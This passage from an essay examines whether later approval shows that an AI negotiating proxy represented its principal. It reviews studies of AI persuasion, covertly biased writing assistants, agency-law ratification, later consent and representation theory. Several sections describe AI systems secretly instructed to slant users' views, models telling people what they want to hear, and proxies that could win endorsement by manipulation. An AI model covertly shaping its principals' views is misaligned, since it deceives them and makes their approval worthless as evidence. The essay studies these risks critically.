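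Chan and colleagues also asked some participants, before they made any decisions, whether they agreed with their assessment, much as the council asks Ruth. Of the 67 who had read that they favoured dependents, 46 agreed. Those 46 later chose the longer-lived patient 34% of the time, compared with 81% for the 21 who disagreed. Agreement with a random statement therefore predicted people's later choices quite well. Perhaps they agreed when the statement happened to fit values they already had, or perhaps they tried to act consistently with what they had just said. The group as a whole didn't lean further towards dependents than the control group, which is consistent with agreement mostly reflecting existing values. But some people may have moved towards the assessment and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged. Chan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and advise caution.

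Study 3, with 369 people, compared the supposed AI system with "expert psychologists". Participants told that they favoured life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 60% of the time if the assessment came from the psychologists and 45% if it came from the AI system, compared with 40% in the control group. The psychologists' effect was clear (p < 0.001), but the AI system's could have been chance (p = 0.15). The control group in Study 2 also chose the longer-lived patient 45% of the time, so these percentages evidently vary between samples. Neither source had a clear effect when participants were told that they favoured dependents.

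The assessments contained no reasons, so the difference between the two sources suggests that people deferred more to human experts than to AI. The word "expert" may have contributed to this difference, since nobody described the AI system that way. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and people may now give more weight to an AI system's opinion of them.

### Whether deciding first protects people

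The contrast between Study 1 and Study 2 suggests that people are harder to influence once they have made some decisions of their own. Chan and colleagues think that participants in Study 1 may have settled on a rule during the first ten decisions and then kept to it. If so, recording Ruth's prior answer would give the council a baseline and might also make her less suggestible.

But the order wasn't the only difference between the studies. In Study 1, only one patient's life expectancy varied from pair to pair, which made a rule easy to find. The pairs in Study 2 were more complicated, and the assessments compared the two values directly. Study 1 was also small, with only 32 people in the group whose assessment mentioned life expectancy. We can therefore say only that deciding first may protect people.

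If answering before seeing the proxy's words protects a person's view, the protection is limited. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of trials where the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of trials where it agreed. People have little at stake in such a judgement, but Sim and colleagues' participants also answered first, and they still accepted nearly half of the contrary recommendations about their own resuscitation.

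One hurried answer may protect someone less well than ten decisions through which she learns what she thinks. Asking for her view may also help create it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people formed their preferences when asked, so the wording and the available comparisons affected those preferences. It also reports that making a choice changes later preferences most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. If the council asks Ruth about the setback before the bargaining, she may invent an answer and then feel bound to defend it.

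### Advice with the reasons taken out

A more direct way to test whether reasons persuade people is to give them the same advice with and without an argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, did this with a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Before saying whether this would be right, participants read advice for or against it. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and they deleted the supporting argument for about half of the participants. They analysed answers from the 1,269 people who correctly recalled the advice and its source.

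The table shows the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Whether the advice was for or against pushing the stranger made a large difference. Neither removing the argument nor changing the source made a significant difference. Most people normally reject pushing the stranger, so the advice in favour probably moved more people than the advice against, but there was no group without advice to confirm this.

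These results are hard to explain by persuasion, since a recommendation without an argument worked just as well. They also count against deference to AI in particular, since participants followed ChatGPT about as often as the moral advisor despite considering it less of a moral authority. Something like anchoring remains possible, although Krügel and colleagues favour the explanation that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of it. Ruth's decision about a block of flats is less painful, and people who receive advice on numerical estimates usually stay too close to their own first guess. A figure of six storeys may therefore influence her less than the advice influenced these participants.

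Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument. Among those who followed ChatGPT's advice, the average plausibility rating was 4.31 out of 6 with an argument and 3.49 without one. They also rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible than the same advice from the moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people followed the advice first and found it plausible afterwards. If Ruth tells the council that her proxy's arguments convinced her, she may be describing a justification she found after the figure had changed her view.

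### Changing the label

Other experiments have kept the arguments the same and changed only what people believe about the source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labelling them as written by AI or by a human made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but trust in AI didn't explain this.

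A survey of earlier research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes less consistent results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source was less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. People's opinion of a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

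Labelling a source can make it less persuasive if the label gives people a reason to distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about a mistaken economic belief they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest warning also included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest one, a 28% smaller drop.

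People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so the warning probably changed how they dealt with the reasons as well as how far they trusted the source. It therefore doesn't follow that deference produced 28% of the persuasion. Most of the persuasion remained even when people had cause to be suspicious. Ruth has less cause, because the council has told her that the proxy is on her side.

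### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Ruth only reads her transcript, but HABERMOLT's users can edit their proxy's statements, and those who do are partly writing with a model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side.

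In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people whose assistant had favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations, and an assistant that criticised social media produced a shift of 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small, but participants spent only about six minutes on the whole task and wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the model's words. Few noticed the assistant's slant or its influence on them. Even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion, only 30% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

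Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments alone explain the change. Posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas gradual persuasion should make people lean further as they write. People without a settled opinion may instead have inferred what they thought from what they had just written. Someone who approves a proxy's statement after changing a few words could likewise infer their view from the statement.

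The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions before the task because they worried that participants would feel committed to them. Instead, they asked at the end what people had thought beforehand, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by about 14% of a standard deviation. A council that forgot to record Ruth's prior answer therefore can't fully recover it by asking her later what she used to think.

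A larger project by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote changed attitudes more than static text did. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Those participants can't have inferred their opinion from the model's words in their own posts, so seeing the suggestions must have had some effect by itself.

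Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told Scientific American that his team had warned people about the bias before or after the task and that "nothing helped". But in a medical task described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people were less likely to follow an AI system's incorrect suggestions when they were told how often it was wrong rather than how often it was right. Perhaps warnings work better when people are looking for a definite mistake. Ruth could take such a warning seriously, check every fact in her transcript and find no errors, but still come away with a different opinion.

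*Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even an assistant with no hidden instructions has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest. A proxy makes the same kind of choice whenever it speaks.

People may also approve a text that they know misrepresents them, without changing their minds. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers used the writers' judgements to train models that reduced the objectionable distortions, people accepted the models' text less often. A developer who chose between two proxies by their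 approval rates could therefore pick the one that distorted people's views more.

### How persuasive models have become

The assistant that Jakesch and colleagues used was a weak model by current standards, and it could only finish people's sentences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested much stronger models in open conversation. People in the United Kingdom rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system trying to win their support, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

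Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI systems shifted views another 4.6 points beyond that, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. All of them had recorded an answer beforehand, so recording one doesn't stop people from changing their minds.

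Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the models write. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited a model to human-length messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI system. This suggests that content matters more in a policy discussion than it did in the trolley dilemma. But after the coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation and were barely more persuasive.

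The limited model still shifted people's views by nearly ten points. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, where people's budgets also changed, most of the proxies' messages were much shorter. A council that sends Ruth the full text of a long negotiation may expose her to considerably more persuasion than the people in that experiment received.

The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were meant to persuade the people they talked to. Ruth's proxy was meant to persuade other proxies, and Ruth only reads the exchange later, so the effect on her could be weaker. But the transcript also contains the housing association's arguments for a taller building. If those arguments change her mind, she may endorse her proxy's concession because the other side argued well.

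### When the new view is better

A change in Ruth's view may be a result of learning rather than contamination. If she didn't know that extra floors could pay for lower rents, her opinion after reading the transcript is better informed than her original one. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt argue in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that developers shouldn't simply reward models for leaving users' views unchanged. Such models might prevent people from changing their minds even when they wanted to.

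It is hard to tell good influence from bad without first deciding which opinion is correct. The same three researchers propose comparing a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. The poll can serve as a standard if people who disagree about a policy can still accept it as a fair way to change one's mind.

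Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, took 65 proposals on subjects such as tax, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans rate some of the proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

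Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This held for both the American political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused it.

The resemblance has limits. On the political questions, the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views would be less likely to do. They acknowledge that no deliberative poll is free of bias, since someone has to choose the briefing material. And a model could move people in the same direction as a poll with faulty or one-sided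 arguments. For these reasons they don't want developers to train models to match the polls, but would treat a clear mismatch as a reason to investigate.

Participants' ratings of a conversation were also a poor guide to its influence. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures, including how compelling it was, but the six models had similar effects on their views.

Suppose 40 of 100 residents would have accepted six storeys before the bargaining, and every resident's proxy accepts six. After reading the transcripts, 70 residents approve, including the original 40. The council then runs a deliberative poll with a similar group of residents, and support also rises from 40% to 70%. This is some evidence that the 30 residents who changed their minds did so for good reasons, but the proxies still matched the prior views of only 40 residents. If support in the poll had fallen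 to 20%, the council would have reason to worry about how the transcripts had influenced residents, but the number of matches would still be 40.

The poll would be more relevant if the council had chosen the considered-view standard. Even then, a poll and a set of transcripts can produce the same average while persuading different people. Ruth might be one of the 30 people persuaded by the transcripts, but would still have favoured four storeys after an evening with her neighbours and a panel of experts. When her proxy accepted six storeys, it would then have matched the view she holds now but not the one she would have reached without its transcript.

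## Whether approval given after an act can justify it

A person's approval after an act can support two different claims. The evidential claim is that the act matched what she wanted when it happened. The justifying claim is that her approval itself makes the act acceptable, whatever she wanted beforehand. If a proxy's own words changed her mind, her approval is poor evidence that it represented her original view, but she might still be entitled to accept the deal it made.

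Suppose Daniel asks a friend to sell his car for at least £2,000, and the friend swaps it for a motorcycle. Daniel has never wanted a motorcycle and would have refused the swap if asked beforehand, but after a short ride he says he'll keep it. His approval doesn't show that the friend understood him, but he can't fairly demand the car back next week. The friend could also do what Daniel wanted without having the right to do it. Suppose Daniel had never mentioned selling, and the friend sold the car to the neighbour Daniel had been hoping to offer it to. Daniel could truthfully say that he would have made the same sale and that the friend had no right to make it.

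### Adopting a deal nobody authorised

In agency law, which covers people who act for others, what Daniel did with the motorcycle is called ratification. It differs from ordinary, or "actual", authority. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the thing done, based on what the principal has communicated. This is partly a test of understanding, and Daniel's friend failed it because nobody could reasonably take "sell it for £2,000" to mean "get a motorcycle".

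Ratification requires no such belief. Section 4.01 of the Restatement, which the American Law Institute quotes in a note on a court case, defines it as affirming someone else's earlier act so that the act takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. Daniel's yes changes the legal status of the swap but doesn't improve the friend's poor understanding of him. His yes would have the same legal effect if the friend had misheard him, guessed or ignored him. If anything, a long record of ratified deals is a bad sign, because an agent who stays within their authority doesn't need ratification.

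The law is stricter about what the principal knows. *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the federal courts of the Ninth Circuit in the western United States, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of all relevant events. If the friend hid that the motorcycle had been in a crash, Daniel's approval generally wouldn't bind him. A principal who approves a summary that leaves out a concession is in much the same position. It is harder to judge the approval of someone who received the whole transcript and skimmed it, because she had access to the facts but didn't take them in.

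Silence can also ratify a deal. In *What Amounts To Ratification*, part of a treatise on contracts, Page writes that going along with a contract counts if the person knows the facts and the other side performs its part or otherwise changes its position as a result. A person can also ratify a contract by keeping its benefits, so Daniel would ratify the swap by knowingly riding the motorcycle for a month. The condition that the other side must have acted on the silence suggests that the rule exists partly to protect people who relied on it, a different purpose from finding out what the silent person wanted. Silence on HABERMOLT, where users may never have opened the opinions they left unrevised, wouldn't meet the knowledge requirement.

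Under another rule in the Restatement, an agent who seeks consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every fact likely to affect the principal's judgement. The consent must concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could ordinarily expect, so a general "do whatever you think best" isn't enough. An agent who acts for several principals in one transaction must tell each of them about the others. A designer who uses one language model as the proxy for both sides of a bargain might reasonably adopt that last requirement.

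All of this applies to proxies only by analogy, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who agree that one will act for the other, and a language model isn't a legal person. The analogy is still useful because it shows that a legal system can let people adopt acts they never authorised without assuming that they had wanted those acts all along.

### Consenting to something already done

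Philosophers have asked whether later approval can morally justify an act, as ratification can legally authorize one. Most of their examples involve paternalism, which Rosemary Carter, in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), defines as coercive interference with someone primarily for that person's own welfare.

Gerald Dworkin raised the idea in 1972, as Chwang (2009) recounts in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. Dworkin compared a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom, and he emphasised what the child "will come to welcome" rather than what the child welcomes now. He presented this as a limit on parental power. A parent who restricts a child in ways the child will never accept has gone too far, but the child's later acceptance isn't enough to justify a restriction.

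Carter turned the suggestion into a general theory. In her view, paternalism is justified if and only if it meets a condition based on the person's actual consent. The consent could come before or after the interference, and a disposition to consent if asked could be enough. Her definition of paternalism excludes interference mainly for somebody else's benefit, so the theory does not excuse someone who interferes for their own convenience and happens to win approval later.

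Critics replied that nobody can consent to an act that has already happened. Donald VanDeVeer argued that people have a right until they give it up, so it is hard to see how giving it up on Tuesday could have freed someone to ignore it on Monday. Chwang answers that consenting to an act essentially means not minding it, in the practical sense of giving up any claim to compensation, which people can do afterwards as well as before.

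On this account, consent differs from gratitude. VanDeVeer imagined a gang that knocks a traveller out, which keeps him off a plane that later explodes. The traveller is glad to be alive but can still take the gang to court. Conversely, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and said so. A button marked "endorse" doesn't distinguish between a user who is glad of a result and one who has no complaint about how it came about.

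VanDeVeer's other objection was about luck. Suppose someone interferes with you for your own good, confidently expecting your approval, and lightning kills you before you can give it. If only actual approval justifies the act, it is wrong because you died before approving it. Chwang thinks we can judge acts either by what actually happens or by what it was reasonable to expect, as long as we treat earlier and later consent alike. Luck can affect earlier consent too, as when a surgeon relies on a consent form that someone has forged.

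If a reasonable expectation of consent is what justifies an act, though, the later approval does not. Chwang accepts this, and says that on this view the moral authority comes from the justified expectation. The approval only confirms a prediction. An agent who knows a person well can make that prediction confidently, but so can an agent who is good at persuading people.

In the most uncomfortable case for the theory, a man has sex with women who refuse him, because he has good reason to believe they will change their attitude later. This is rape, whatever they say afterwards. Chwang suggests that people who judge the case intuitively may be confusing gladness with consent, but he is willing to grant that the man acts wrongly. He attributes this to special rules for sex, under which a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given earlier or later. He contrasts sex with backing out of an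 agreement to sell some Beatles albums, where a change of mind deserves less protection. This is a large concession, because a defender of later consent then has to say which other matters work the same way as sex, and medical treatment is an obvious candidate.

Other theories give later approval a smaller role. *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on The Victorian Web, considers someone who stops a stranger from crossing an unsafe bridge. The stranger's later objection doesn't make the interference wrong, provided the rescuer didn't know he would object, but it does make it wrong to interfere again.

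### Approval that the act itself produces

If later approval makes an act right, then any act that reliably produces approval of itself is justified. Chwang's extreme example is a scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting to what he does to them. Cults get a similar result more slowly by raising children to accept the restrictions placed on them. Ordinary parents also teach their children many of the values the children will later use to judge them, and few people consider that illegitimate.

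Chwang first replies that a person's opinion from before the brainwashing counts for more than the opinion after it. This gives the earlier opinion moral weight as well as value as evidence, but it doesn't help with a child who never had one. In that case, he looks at what caused the approval, and rejects it if the intervention bypassed the person's reasoning. A pedestrian whom someone drags back from an unsafe bridge can still decide for himself whether he approves. Chwang admits that he leaves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable causes vague. This matters for proxies because a reader may use her own reasoning to assess a one-sided but intelligent argument and still reach a conclusion she wouldn't have reached with a fairer one.

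He also points out that brainwashing someone into consenting beforehand would be just as bad, so the objection isn't specific to later consent. That is true in principle, but in practice someone who is asked first can still stop the act, whereas anyone who asks later can use the act's results to influence the answer.

Later approval can be a bad guide even without manipulation. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a case where it works well. She is deciding whether to write a paper or go to a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she writes, and concludes that she should. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad to have had it, but that still seems a poor reason to conceive at fourteen.

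Both arguments appear to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it later, and you will be no worse placed to judge it then. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If you know that tomorrow, with at least as much evidence, you will reasonably be 90% confident of something, you should arguably be 90% confident today, because you can treat your future self as an expert.

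Harman argues that the principle fails for desires because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, while what it is reasonable to prefer can change with people's attachments and characters. The young mother reasonably prefers the life that contains her child, even if she recognises that waiting would have been much better for her. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason. Her later preference is neither irrational nor mistaken, but it doesn't support the earlier choice.

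The girl would probably also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a different child, so her gladness alone would support both choices. Harman doesn't think this fully explains the mistake, because someone could reply that both choices must then be reasonable, and she thinks conceiving at fourteen would still be unreasonable. Even so, if a principal would have approved of either of two incompatible deals, her approval can't be a reason to favour the one her proxy made.

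Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves is closer to what a persuasive proxy might do. A person who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority could expect the army to make her tough and respectful, and to make her value those traits. She would be glad she had joined, but largely because joining had changed the standards she judged it by. Harman would allow the argument where a person's gladness indicates that the choice was best in the ways that matter to her, as with the paper. On this view, later approval doesn't justify the choice by itself and is only evidence that it was best in those ways.

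Preferences can also adjust to the options available. The social theorist Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's desire shrinks to fit his options without his noticing. He hasn't deliberately restrained it or learned anything about the grapes. Elster's broader objection was to theories that judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants, since the arrangement may have reduced those wants to fit what it offers.

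Elster thought that reversibility could help to distinguish adaptation from learning. If Daniel's car is permanently gone, he may decide that he never much liked driving. If the car were returned, an adaptive preference should fade, but one based on what he had learned about himself should last. Approval of an irreversible deal is therefore particularly hard to interpret, because the person has a motive to accept it and no chance to show what they would choose if the alternative were available again.

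### Psychiatric patients who come to agree

Doctors sometimes admit people to psychiatric hospitals against their will, on the assumption that illness prevents those people from seeing that they need treatment. One justification, which the psychiatrist Alan Stone called the "thank you" theory, is that patients may later be grateful to the doctors who overrode them. Several research teams have asked patients afterwards whether they were.

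In *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 293 voluntary and 140 involuntary patients at two American hospitals. They asked whether the patients believed they needed to be in hospital, first within 48 hours of admission and again about a month after discharge, so the study has an earlier answer to compare with the later one. In a larger project, *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues followed only involuntary patients, in eleven European countries. They asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?", and counted any answer above the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale as approval. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, also summarises a one-year follow-up in England by Priebe's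 group.

| Study | First interviewed | Interviewed later | Share approving later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | 433 | 270 (62%), about a month after discharge | 52% of the 64 who had first said they didn't need hospital |
| Priebe and colleagues, Europe | 2,326 | 1,809 (78%), one month after admission | 55% |
| Priebe and colleagues, Europe | 2,326 | 1,613 (69%), three months after admission | 63% |
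| English follow-up | 778 | About half, after one year | 40% |

The 52% is high, especially since only 5% of the patients who had first said they needed hospital changed their minds the other way. But many of the patients who had said they didn't need hospital had entered voluntarily. Among those whom doctors had committed, who are the patients the "thank you" theory was meant for, only 39% had changed their minds by the end.

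Even the patients who changed their minds weren't obviously thankful. On average, patients reported no less coercion at the later interview than at the first, and they felt no more positive about being in hospital. Gardner and colleagues use this to rule out that patients were simply in a better mood and so more positive about everything. They can't rule out that some patients had been ambivalent at admission and found it easier to say so once nobody was pressing them. These patients' later approval would reveal a view they had partly held all along.

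A patient can accept that she needed treatment without being pleased about how she got it. In a South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of participants recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about their admission. Katsakou and colleagues found that some patients had mixed views. These patients believed hospital had prevented further harm but thought a shorter, voluntary stay or help in the community might have been enough.

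The European figures can't show how many patients changed their minds, because Priebe and colleagues didn't report what patients had thought of the admission at the start. Some may have agreed with it from the first day. In the Norwegian study, nearly a third of involuntary patients said after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. If one of them approved of the admission three months later, that wouldn't have to mean they had changed their mind.

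Dropout also makes the European result less certain. At three months, 1,497 of the original 2,326 people answered the question, and about 943 of them approved. The approval rate for the original group would have been 41% if everyone who didn't answer had disapproved, and 76% if they had all approved. The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme. The people who stayed in the study resembled the original group in age, sex and diagnosis, but they may have had a different opinion of their admission. The original group included only half of the eligible patients, since some were too unwell, left early or refused.

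Half of the patients were still in hospital at the one-month interview, and some may have approved in the hope of leaving sooner. The comparison between countries shows little sign of this. Fewer than half approved in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Poland, where the largest shares were still in hospital, compared with 71% in Italy, where almost everyone had left. But the countries differed in many other ways, so some patients may still have approved for this reason.

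Approval after three months ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. Priebe and colleagues found some tendency for patients to be more positive where the law protected them better, but this left much of the variation unexplained, and people in different countries may use rating scales differently. Treatment after admission may also affect approval. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a later analysis from the same European project, 58% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others. If approval justifies an admission, one of two identical decisions to admit could be right and the other wrong because of what the ward staff did the following week.

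The answer also depends on when patients are asked. At 20 English hospitals in the linked national study, approval was 45% after one month, 50% after three months and 40% after one year. Different people dropped out at each stage, so we can't conclude that patients came to approve and then changed their minds. Still, the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what a defender of later consent should say about a person who becomes grateful and afterwards regrets it, and these figures give her question practical importance. Chwang replies that people also waver before an act, which is true but doesn't help a hospital decide when to ask.

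Later approval can't show that the admission matched the patient's will at the time, at least for those who had said no. The approval might match what they would have wanted when well, but neither study had an answer from before the illness to compare it with. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, holds that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, this suggests that doctors may have been right not to give the earlier refusals too much weight, though it doesn't cancel them. On the view that a justified expectation of consent licenses an act, 39% is a poor basis for expecting consent from a committed patient who says she doesn't need hospital, so doctors who admit her need another reason, such as danger to her or to others.

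Some patients never come to approve of their involuntary admission. *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment* (Linstow and Urfer-Parnas, 2025) reports interviews with nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge, none of whom considered their admission wholly necessary. They said they had been angry, stressed or entirely well, but not psychotic. Their illness may still have prevented them from seeing how unwell they had been. But if doctors count agreement as recovery and discount disagreement as a symptom, no answer from a patient could count against the admission.

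Ruth's approval of six storeys is easier to use than a patient's, because she isn't confined and can say what she knew. If she knew the parking would go and accepted that, the council can treat her as having adopted the bargain, even if she would have rejected it the week before. But if she missed the loss of parking, her approval shouldn't bind her on it. Either way, the council shouldn't take her approval as evidence that her proxy understood her, and can't treat it as permission for the next plan unless it has grounds to expect her approval there too. Those grounds would be weak if she would have been equally content with five storeys and the parking kept, or if she approved only because she believed the matter was closed. If she had said no after the builders arrived, the flats would still go up, but the council would have to stop using that proxy to speak for her.

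## When a representative shapes the view it is judged by

A false acceptance rate measures Ruth's answer against the view she held before disclosure, so it counts any persuasion by her proxy as an error. Elected politicians spend much of their time trying to change what voters want, and voters then judge them by the opinions that result, yet few people conclude that politicians can't represent anyone. Some political theorists argue that shaping people's views is an ordinary part of representing them. If they are right, Ruth's yes could count in her proxy's favour even if the proxy persuaded her to give it.

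### Acting for someone who can object

Most of this debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes, Pitkin defines representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". This gives the representative more room than another idea she found tempting, that a representative should act as the principal would have acted. Under Pitkin's definition, the representative uses independent judgement about what would serve the principal. But the principal can also judge for herself, so her wishes matter even when she hasn't expressed them. When she has a wish, the representative should follow it unless the principal's own interests give a good reason not to.

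Ruth's proxy knew that she wanted to keep the parking and gave it up anyway. On Pitkin's account, this isn't necessarily a failure, but it needs an explanation based on Ruth's interests. "Lower rents will matter more to you as a tenant than a parking space" is the right kind of reason, whether or not it is a good one, but "The building needed an entrance" isn't, because it doesn't refer to her interests.

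Pitkin gives later approval a limited role. She treats acceptance by the represented as the test of symbolic representation, in which someone stands for a group as a monarch might stand for a nation. When a representative acts on people's behalf, the test is whether the action served their interests. Pitkin expects that people who are well represented will not usually object to what is done in their name, and she takes serious, persistent conflict as a sign that something has gone wrong. If Ruth objected, the council would therefore have to justify what her proxy did. Her approval would remove the conflict without showing that the bargain was good for her.

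The weak point is the word "interest". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify people's objective interests, and falls back on judging representatives by the reasons they give for going against people's preferences. The philosopher Brian Barry proposed that a policy is in someone's interest if it gives them more opportunity to get what they want, whatever that is. The council could then assess the bargain without deciding which of Ruth's opinions to use. But the cheap flats would give her more options and the lost parking fewer, so someone would still have to weigh one against the other.

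### Voting for an opinion that voters don't hold yet

Suppose a councillor votes for a depot plan in March, when most people in her ward oppose it. She expects them to like it by the election fourteen months later, and spends those months holding meetings about rents. They come to support the plan and re-elect her. She still failed them if we judge her vote by what they wanted in March.

In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge describes "anticipatory" representation, in which politicians aim at what voters will reward at the next election. She contrasts it with the traditional "promissory" kind, in which voters judge politicians by their campaign promises. Because voters' preferences can change between elections, those they expressed at the last one don't necessarily determine how an anticipatory representative should act.

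*Participation without Representation?* applies this distinction to the American health reform of 2010. Democratic legislators' votes matched the preferences of younger adults but not the stated preferences of their older constituents, although older people take part in politics at high rates. The legislators may have expected older voters to support the reform later, or they may simply have put younger people first. The votes fit both explanations, so a representative who ignored a group could still claim to have anticipated its later views.

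A politician who expects to be judged by voters' future opinions has a motive to influence them. Mansbridge separates education from manipulation. Education changes voters' minds through arguments on the merits and serves their interests, while manipulation uses means such as deception to lead them to a choice that doesn't serve their interests. A politician can win the next election either way, so the result doesn't show which one took place. People who disagree about what is good for voters will also disagree about whether a politician educated or manipulated them.

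For this reason, Mansbridge judges anticipatory representation by the political system as a whole and the quality of its public discussion, rather than by comparing one voter with one representative. This makes it awkward to score a proxy by retrospective endorsement, which examines only one person and one representative.

If a developer trained a proxy to reach whatever bargain its principal was most likely to endorse afterwards, the proxy would be an anticipatory representative. Its approval rate couldn't show whether it had educated people or manipulated them.

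### Preferences that representation helps to form

The political theorist Lisa Disch took the argument further in 2011. Researchers have found that people's political preferences depend heavily on context. This is alarming if a democracy is supposed to respond to preferences that citizens already hold, because few of those preferences may be stable enough to respond to. Disch faults that expectation rather than the citizens. People often need parties and campaigns to turn a vague concern into a preference that somebody can act on, and this process also exposes them to manipulation.

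If Disch is right, agreement with people's prior preferences can't be the only standard for judging a representative. Ruth may have told the interviewer that she wanted four storeys because a residents' group had put that figure on a leaflet. If the interview had taken place before the leaflet arrived, she might have answered differently. The council would have no obvious reason to treat the leaflet's influence as part of her real view and the transcript's influence as a distortion of it.

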